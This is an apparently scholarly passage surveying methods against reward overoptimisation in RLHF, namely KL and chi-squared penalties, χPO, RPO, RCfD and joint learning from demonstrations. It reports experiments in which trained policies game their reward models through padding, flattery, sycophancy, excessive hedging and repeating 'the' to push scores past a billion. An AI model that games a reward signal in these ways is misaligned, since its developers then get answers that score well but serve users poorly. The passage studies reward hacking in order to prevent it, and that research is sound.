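*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recommends that developers who use a penalty let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But KL divergence measures exploitation imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

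### Extreme scores at almost no KL cost

The penalty can also fail while the KL divergence stays close to zero. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the usefulness of an answer and X is the error in its score. Whether the penalty works depends partly on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, however small. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a normal distribution is.

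#### Heavy-tailed error

Suppose errors make the reward heavy-tailed, so that the chance of a reward above x under the base policy is 1/x³ for any x of at least 1. Now take a policy that matches the base policy except that it gives answers with rewards above some threshold t more often, so that they make up 10/t of its output.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | Gain in average reward | KL from the base policy (nats) |
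|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

As the threshold rises, the policy can get the same gain from fewer of these answers, and the KL divergence added by making each one more likely grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. The total KL divergence therefore approaches zero. Replacing 10 with a larger number gives a larger gain, and the KL divergence is still negligible if the threshold is high enough. With a normal distribution and an SD of 1, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

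Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. In the last row of the table, 99.999% of the answers come from the same distribution as before, so average usefulness hardly changes unless usefulness is heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart. In the earlier formula for π*, the total Z is infinite for every β, so the KL-penalised objective has no maximum.

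The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL-penalised run would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could still make the policy more useful. They are more worried about runs that adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. When the divergence is fixed, making the extreme errors more extreme is an easy way to raise the reward.

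They tested such a run with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a KL target of 0.5. A reward model stood in for true usefulness, and the researchers added an artificial error to it, a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the policy filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen under a KL target, not that it is common.

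#### Light-tailed, independent error

The penalty works much better if usefulness V and error X are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that, in this case, if usefulness has no upper limit, the average usefulness of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. When the tails are thin enough, as in a normal distribution, the reason follows from the formula for π*. The weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so training reweights usefulness and error separately, and usefulness rises exactly as it would if V alone were the reward.

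With normal distributions, the share of the proxy reward gain that is real equals the ratio of variances given earlier for random errors, whatever the KL coefficient. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the movement is worthwhile because the errors are independent of the true reward.

The tails of the error distribution matter in the same way for other kinds of optimisation. Kwa and colleagues also studied accepting only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average usefulness returns to its starting level if the error is heavy-tailed, because extreme scores then almost always come from extreme errors. If the error is independent and sufficiently light-tailed, usefulness keeps rising. In their best-of-N simulations, which used up to 65,536 candidates, usefulness rose throughout when the error was normal. In five of six cases with heavy-tailed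 errors (lognormal or Student's t), usefulness rose at first but began to fall at about 100 or 1,000 candidates.

#### The tails of two reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's were slightly skewed towards high values, with one outlier, and the tests were inconclusive about whether the tail was heavy. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic base policy.

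Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one had a log-probability of −1339.70 under Llama 2 7B-chat. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of about

0.01·(log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats.

The paper prints a minus sign before 1339.70, which would make the divergence negative, an impossible result, but its stated total of 13.35 is correct. The average reward would rise by only 0.026 according to the paper, or 0.019 according to the subtraction printed beside that figure. For the same 13.35 nats, a normally distributed reward could rise by about five standard deviations. This sequence was therefore far too improbable, and its score far too low, to produce catastrophic Goodhart.

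These tests are reassuring but limited. Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are also light-tailed but do not prove it, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The two reward models are also old and small by current standards.

#### Why rater bias breaks the assumption

Light-tailed error can still be exploited if it depends on usefulness. Kwa and colleagues think this explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though open reward models appear to be light-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, usefulness V is normally distributed with an SD of 1. The error has an SD of 2 for middling answers (V between −1 and 1) and is zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of usefulness. Yet almost all the highest proxy scores belong to middling answers, so selecting more strictly on the proxy eventually brings average usefulness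 back to zero.

Rater bias links errors in the score more directly to lower usefulness. Suppose that agreeing with a user's false belief lowers usefulness by one point but adds two points to the score because raters like agreement. Agreeing answers then score one point higher than corrections. If 20% of the base policy's answers agree, training with a KL coefficient of β = 1 raises that to 40%, and average usefulness falls from −0.2 to −0.4. At β = 10 the fall is smaller, but training doesn't improve usefulness at any β. This happens even though the error never exceeds two points and so has no heavy tail. Padding causes the same problem if it wastes the reader's time but wins comparisons.

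### Chi-squared penalties

A different penalty can make rare answers much more expensive. Where the KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π0(y) over the new policy's answers, the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

χ²(π‖π0) = E[π(y)/π0(y)] − 1.

If a policy always gives an answer that π0 gave once in a million tries, its KL divergence from π0 is 13.8 and its chi-squared divergence is 999,999. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 as the threshold rises, but the chi-squared divergence climbs from about 10,000 to about 100 million. Under a chi-squared penalty, a policy can't raise its average score this way while keeping the penalty small. If a score has a finite SD under π0, its average can rise by at most that SD times √χ².

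#### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this limit to guarantee a minimum level of true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ across the base policy's answers. Measure both in SDs from their averages. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1−ρ²) times an error, where the error has an SD of one and no correlation with the true reward. The average error can rise by at most √χ², so

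true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1−ρ²)·√χ²] / ρ.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the policy has a chi-squared divergence of 1. If the proxy reward has risen by 1 SD, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 SDs. If the proxy has risen by only 0.5 SDs, the bound is −0.125 SDs, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger.

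This theorem doesn't require independent errors, so it also applies to rater bias if the true reward means actual quality. But a developer can't calculate the correlation without measuring that quality. The guarantee also covers only the average over all prompts. A reward can correlate well with quality overall and still favour the worse answer whenever a user is mistaken. The policy can then become more sycophantic on those prompts without contradicting the theorem, if it improves enough elsewhere.

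Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in an RLHF experiment, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They trained with five random seeds and reported the median true reward for the best coefficient of each penalty.

| Training | True reward (SD across seeds) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 (0.80) |
| KL penalty | 16.81 (0.27) |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 (0.07) |

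Either penalty prevented a collapse. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better, but the difference was small compared with the variation between seeds under the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more in practice because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best coefficient, and a developer usually can't. They did not train a policy on the "true" reward model because enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

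When a system takes many steps, small changes to each step can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising changes in how often the policy reaches each situation, rather than in its individual actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalties on the situations reached gave a large improvement over the base policy, while penalties on individual actions gave none. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

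#### χPO

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) applies the idea to DPO. Its method, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π(y)/π0(y), and caps the resulting score differences. The corresponding objective penalises both the chi-squared and KL divergences. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under a KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are roughly 11 and 22,000.

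The mixed penalty affects rare and common traits very differently. The next table shows the optimal share of answers with a trait that adds one point to the score, when the answers don't otherwise differ.

| Share under the base policy | β | KL penalty | Chi-squared and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 96% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 1 | 40% | 29% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 99.98% | 98% |

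At β = 0.1, the mixed penalty holds the rare trait below 1% but lets the common one become dominant. A KL penalty would need a β of about 0.46 to hold the rare trait at the same level, and the common trait would then reach only 69%. Chi-squared penalties are therefore suited to preventing strange answers that the reward model has hardly seen, but they protect much less against padding or agreement, which the base policy already produces often.

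Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far χPO's average reward can fall below that of any benchmark policy. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is one plus the benchmark's chi-squared divergence from π0. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons. C is small when π0 also gives the benchmark's answers fairly often, so χPO can learn to match a good policy of this kind from relatively little data. Ordinary DPO lacks this guarantee, because the data it needs can depend on the policy that π0 covers worst, even when π0 covers the benchmark well.

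The proof assumes that the base policy generated the compared answers, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that differences in the network's implied rewards are bounded. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues' most important assumption for rater bias is that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, using the true reward. If raters like flattery, the true reward under this assumption includes it, and the guarantee implies that χPO will learn to supply it efficiently.

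## Whether adding demonstration data reduces exploitation

A KL penalty discourages good and bad changes alike, so researchers have also tried adding demonstrations back into preference training. This is reasonable because imitation has an endpoint, which is matching the demonstrations, while comparisons often don't set one. But four quite different methods fit this description, and the text they add often wasn't written by people as examples for the model.

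| Method | What it adds | Text in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-ptx | A loss for predicting ordinary text | Pretraining data |
| Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) | A loss for copying answers, alongside DPO | Answers that won comparisons |
| Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD) | A target for the score | Human film reviews, and summaries that won comparisons |
| Joint reward learning | Copied answers as evidence about the reward | Answers that won comparisons, and model-written dialogues |

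### Mixing in pretraining text

Raising the KL coefficient did not fully restore InstructGPT's scores on reading-comprehension tests. Ouyang and colleagues had more success when they continued to train the model on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Their method, PPO-ptx, maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π0) + γ·E[log π(t)],

where t is a passage of pretraining text and γ is the weight of the new term. Scores improved on every test where RLHF had lowered them, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model overtook the original GPT-3. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. Raters liked the answers about as much as before.

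The pretraining term has little direct effect on exploitation, because it measures how well the model predicts ordinary documents, not how it answers users. A policy could predict newspaper articles very well and still pad every answer. The term affects answers only because the same network predicts documents and answers users. If the network could treat documents and user prompts completely separately, its best answers would be the same with or without the pretraining text.

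Excessive hedging, which raters probably encouraged, survived in the largest PPO-ptx model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour such hedging because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They chose this example to illustrate the fault and did not count how often it occurred. Their raters recorded invented facts and failures to follow instructions, but had no separate item for length, flattery or overconfidence.

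Alibaba used the same technique for its Qwen chat models. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with Alibaba's reward model, the KL penalty alone was enough to protect common sense and reading comprehension, though not necessarily coding and mathematics. The pretraining term worked only with far more pretraining text than reinforcement learning data. A small weight on this term had little effect, while a large one kept the policy from learning behaviour the reward model scored highly. A large weight might therefore limit exploitation, but it would also limit useful changes.

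InstructGPT's human-written demonstrations influence the final policy only through its starting point and the KL penalty, whether or not the developer adds pretraining text.

### Adding a copying loss to DPO

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, combine DPO with a supervised loss. To show why, they use an example with one prompt and three possible answers, a, b and c, whose true scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. The base policy gives a and b 45% of the time each and c 10% of the time. The only data is one comparison, in which a beat b.

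Because a and b are equally likely under the base policy, the DPO loss is

log(1 + [π(b)/π(a)]^β).

As in the earlier three-answer example, if the policy never gives b and sometimes gives a, this loss is zero however the policy splits probability between a and c. The supervised loss, −log π(a), depends on that split.

| Probabilities of a, b and c | DPO loss | Supervised loss | Average true score |
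|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 (base policy) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

DPO can therefore minimize its loss with a policy worse than the one it started from. Adding the supervised loss with any positive weight leaves the last row as the only optimum.

The result depends on the rater picking the better answer. Suppose that a is a flattering answer with a true score of 0.5 and b is an honest one with a true score of 1. The combined loss still makes the policy give a every time, so its average true score is 0.5, compared with 0.68 for the base policy. The supervised loss keeps the policy from giving c, which no rater has seen, but makes it copy the rater's mistake.

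#### The adversarial reward

Liu and colleagues derive the supervised loss from a more general idea, which is to train the policy against a deliberately pessimistic reward model. The policy maximises the following quantity, while the reward model minimises it:

η·(E[r(y) − r(y′)] − β·KL(π‖π0)) + L(r).

Here y is an answer from the policy, y′ is a baseline answer, L(r) is the reward model's loss on the comparisons and η is a weight. The reward model is trained both to fit the comparisons and to give the policy's answers low scores. Lowering the score of c doesn't affect the fit, because c appears in no comparison, but lowering the score of a would make the fit worse. Moving to c therefore doesn't increase the policy's reward. The baseline is needed because the comparisons determine only differences between scores.

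Under certain conditions on the set of possible reward models, the minimisation and maximisation can swap places. For any fixed reward, the best policy is then the π* derived earlier, and its KL-penalised score is β·log Z. Since r(y′) equals β·log[π*(y′)/π0(y′)] + β·log Z, subtracting the baseline's score leaves

β·log Z − r(y′) = −β·log[π*(y′)/π0(y′)].

Training does not change π0, so minimising this is the same as minimising −β·log π*(y′), a supervised loss on the baseline answer. Writing the reward in L(r) in terms of the policy gives the DPO loss, as before. The objective for RPO is therefore

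ηβ·E[−log π(y′)] + the DPO loss.

DPO already contains a KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. They say that changing the penalty's weight, β, only rescales the update from each comparison, whereas adding the supervised loss changes the update's direction.

#### What the comparisons must cover

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy's true reward can fall below that of any chosen benchmark policy. Like the limit for χPO, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons.

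The comparisons must cover the benchmark policy's answers well enough, but they don't need to cover bad answers such as c. For each candidate reward model, we can divide its average error when comparing the benchmark's answers with the baseline's by its typical error on pairs like those in the data. The coverage coefficient C is the largest of these ratios, or zero if they are all negative. If C is small, a reward model that predicts the data well can't be badly wrong about the benchmark. The main term in the limit is proportional to C² + 1, so raising C from 1 to 10 makes it about 50 times larger.

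This condition helps explain why Liu and colleagues copy the winning answers. The comparisons have to cover the baseline as well as the benchmark, so answers taken from the comparisons are an obvious choice for the baseline. Human demonstrations from another source could protect better against rater bias, but the guarantee might not apply to them. The proof also shares χPO's assumption about raters, so any flattery they like counts as part of the true reward.

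#### Experiments with 7-billion-parameter models

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two models with around 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other on Gemma. They trained the models to imitate the chosen answers, with η set to 0.005. The probability of the chosen answers fell during DPO but stayed notably higher with the supervised loss. They take this as evidence of less overoptimisation, but the supervised loss directly trains the models to raise that probability, so some improvement was to be expected.

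GPT-4 preferred the new models to the DPO models 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. Each figure comes from only 150 examples, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives marks out of ten, scores rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral model's win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 17.3% to 21.0%, but only from 21.2% to 23.3% after a correction for length. Part of the uncorrected gain may have come from longer answers. The Gemma model's win rate hardly changed on either measure. These tests didn't measure flattery or overconfidence, and GPT-4 judged all of them, so the models' scores could have risen because their answers matched GPT-4's preferences.

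#### How much copying holds a bias back

The supervised loss can still limit a bias when the copied answers share it. In an earlier example, a trait appeared in 20% of the chosen answers, 2% of the rejected ones and 12% of the base policy's. At the optimum of DPO with β = 1, it appeared in 63% of answers. The next table shows how this share changes when a supervised loss is added with different weights. In the last column, the supervised loss uses human demonstrations, 5% of which have the trait, instead of the chosen answers.

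| Weight of the supervised loss | Copying chosen answers | Copying human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 34% |
| 1 | 25% | 13% |
| Supervised loss alone | 20% | 5% |

With a small weight on copying, the trait still ends up far more common than in the base policy, whichever answers the policy copies. A large weight keeps the trait close to its rate in the copied answers, so the source of those answers matters much more. These weights aren't directly comparable with those in real training, where an answer has hundreds of tokens and many traits.

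Some experimental evidence suggests that adding a supervised loss isn't a reliable remedy for sycophancy. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, ORPO, which like RPO includes a supervised loss, spread sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. This is only indirect evidence about RPO, because ORPO differs from it in other ways, including having no reference to the base policy.

### Giving the score a target

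A learned reward usually has no level at which an answer is good enough. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, supply one by scoring a demonstration with the same reward model. If d is the demonstration for a prompt, their method, RCfD, trains the policy to maximise

−(r(y) − r(d))².

The reward is highest, at zero, when the policy matches the demonstration's score. Going above that score reduces the reward as much as falling below it. The policy no longer benefits from finding answers with extreme scores, but it also loses reward for answers that are better than the demonstration.

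#### Film reviews

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B continued positive film reviews from their first ten tokens. The rest of each original review, written by a person, served as the demonstration. A small classifier scored how positive the text was. A larger Llama 2 model then judged whether each review was positive and whether a person seemed to have written it.

| Training | Average score | Judged positive | Judged human-written |
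|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Base model | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| SFT | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Maximising, no KL penalty | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| Maximising, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| Maximising, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| Matching the demonstration's score | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

Without a penalty, maximising the score produced reviews that rarely seemed human. Matching the demonstration's score avoided this, and the reviews were positive more often than after SFT. The best KL penalty did slightly better on both of the judge's measures, but Rita and colleagues didn't need to search for a suitable β when they matched the score.

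#### Reaching the target with a worse answer

The target applies only to the score, so a policy can reach it without resembling the demonstration. Suppose the reward model's score is an answer's quality plus 0.4 points for each standard deviation (50 words) of extra length.

| Answer | Quality | Length (words) | Score | Reward under RCfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.0 | 200 | 1.0 | 0 |
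| Padded and worse | 0.2 | 300 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Better, same length | 1.5 | 200 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Same quality, heavily padded | 1.0 | 400 | 2.6 | −2.56 |

The method prevents unlimited padding, but it gives the highest possible reward to the worse 300-word answer but not to the better 200-word one. If padding is easier to learn than improving content, the policy may reach the target by padding.

Rita and colleagues' experiment on Wikipedia text shows that a policy can match the reward of human text without writing text that passes as human. The reward was the average log-probability that a frozen language model assigned to each token. Human text averaged −1.95 and the RCfD policy's text −1.94, but the judge classified 73% of the human passages as human-written and only 33% of the policy's. Maximising the same reward raised the average to −0.19 but produced repetitive text, and the judge classified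 only 1% of it as human-written.

#### Summaries of Reddit posts

The summarisation experiment measured length as well as the score. Its demonstrations were about 22,000 model-written summaries that raters had confidently chosen over another summary, so they could carry the raters' biases.

| Training | Average score | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| Base model | 0.45 | 115 |
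| SFT | 0.03 | 44 |
| Maximising, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 |
| Maximising, β = 0.12 | 3.92 | 136 |
| Matching the demonstration's score | 4.17 | 138 |
| Maximising with a tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 |
| Matching score and length | 4.23 | 39 |

Matching the score alone produced summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations, and the tuned KL penalty produced summaries of nearly the same length. Rita and colleagues fixed the problem by giving length its own target, which reduced the average to 39 tokens without lowering the score. This works when a developer knows which trait to watch and can measure it. Length is easy to count, but a similar target for flattery would need a detector, which would bring the difficulties described earlier.

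The tuned length penalty worked almost as well, but the developer had to find the right weight, whereas the demonstrations supplied that information automatically. With DPO after SFT, by contrast, responses grew from 44 tokens to 128 by the end of training.

This experiment provides less evidence on preventing a collapse in quality, because quality didn't obviously collapse even in the policy trained without any penalty. The judge approved of 99% of that policy's summaries and thought 98% seemed human. But the judge was fairly crude. It called 74% of the 44-token SFT summaries verbose, compared with 41% of the 40-token demonstrations. Rita and colleagues say such judgements are mainly useful for detecting extreme failures. They didn't test for flattery or overconfidence.

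RCfD also needs a demonstration for every training prompt. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the fairness of the reward model and the quality of the starting model. They suggest that it may avoid copying the demonstrators' style because it uses only the demonstrations' scores. For the same reason, it couldn't keep the summaries short without a separate length target.

### Learning the reward from demonstrations and comparisons

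A more thorough approach is to let demonstrations change the reward itself. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, look for a reward r that maximises

w·E[log π_r(d)] − L(r),

where L(r) is again the loss on the comparisons, d is a demonstration and w is a weight. The policy π_r is the one that maximises r with a KL penalty. A good reward must therefore predict the raters' choices and also lead to a policy that would plausibly have written the demonstrations.

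PPO first improves the policy under the current reward, then the reward model is updated, and the two steps repeat. The reward model learns from a batch of comparisons and from demonstrations paired with the policy's latest answers. On the demonstrations, each update makes the same correction as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, raising their scores and lowering those of the policy's answers. If the policy starts writing longer answers than the demonstrators, this update lowers the reward for length. Ordinary RLHF has no such correction because its reward model stays fixed. RPO has no separate reward model to correct, although Li and colleagues show that a combined SFT and DPO loss is a simplified version of their objective.

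#### The effect on length

In the earlier length example, raters' preference for long answers added 0.4 points to the reward for each standard deviation of length, and maximising the reward at β = 0.1 raised the average answer from 200 words to 400. Suppose the developer also has human demonstrations that average 200 words, and that training can change only the reward model's weight on length.

| Weight of the demonstrations (w) | Average answer length |
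|---|---|
| 0 | 400 words |
| 0.001 | 361 words |
| 0.01 | 262 words |
| 0.1 | 209 words |

Even a small weight on the demonstrations has a large effect, because a policy that writes 400-word answers gives 200-word demonstrations very low probability. The winners of comparisons would also work fairly well as demonstrations in this case. They average 209 words, and a weight of 0.1 on them would give answers of about 218 words. Repeating the procedure with winners from each new policy would weaken this protection, because the demonstrations would grow longer too.

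This correction can counteract rater bias as well as reward-model error, because the demonstrations differ in length from the answers raters prefer. But it also counteracts real improvements. If raters correctly prefer more thorough answers than the demonstrators wrote, the same update limits how thorough the answers become. It also doesn't correct faults that the demonstrators share with the raters.

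#### Averaging in place of multiplying

Li and colleagues give another reason to expect an improvement. In a simplified case with a short list of possible answers, they show that standard RLHF adds the reward implied by the demonstrations to the reward learned from comparisons, which multiplies the odds from the two sources. Joint learning instead averages the policies implied by each source, giving more weight to the source with more data. They argue that this makes the result less sensitive to a small, noisy set of comparisons.

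Suppose there are two answers, and the first appears in 70 of 100 demonstrations and wins 60 of 100 comparisons. RLHF multiplies odds of 70:30 by odds of 60:40, so it gives the first answer 78% of the time. Joint learning pools the demonstrations and comparisons, and 130 of the 200 choices favor the first answer, so it gives that answer 65% of the time. With 1,000 demonstrations in the same proportions, joint learning gives the first answer 69% of the time, while RLHF stays at 78%.

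Averaging isn't always safer than RLHF. If only 20 of 100 demonstrations flatter the user but flattery wins 60 of 100 comparisons, RLHF flatters 27% of the time and joint learning 40%. Reversing this takes many more demonstrations. With 1,000 in the same proportion, joint learning falls to 24%. Averaging treats a 60% win rate as a wish for flattery in 60% of answers, when it shows only a mild preference for flattery over its alternative. The simplified case also leaves out the base policy and the strong optimisation pressure of the length example, where demonstrations were much more protective.

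#### Experiments with joint learning

Li and colleagues trained Pythia policies of 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. They used 10,000 chosen answers as demonstrations and most of the other data as comparisons, and scored the results with another reward model. Joint learning eventually scored higher than RLHF at every policy size. In a test with the 1-billion-parameter policy, it also stayed closer to a model trained on the demonstrations.

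They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 61,100 comparisons and 208,000 dialogues from UltraChat. GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues, so these demonstrations were not human-written either. They tested the model on six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, mathematics and resistance to common falsehoods. Joint learning did better overall than RLHF, DPO and the simplified combination of SFT and DPO. The jointly trained reward model also predicted preferences better on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench, especially for reasoning.

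These results support the claim that demonstrations improve a learned reward. They are weaker evidence about exploitation, because the reward model that scored the Pythia policies may have favoured long or agreeable answers, and the benchmarks mostly test whether a model gets the right answer. A policy can score well on the reward model and the benchmarks and still flatter its users. A better test would use joint learning with demonstrations that experts wrote without seeing the model's answers, then measure length, agreement with false beliefs and stated confidence as optimisation pressure increased.
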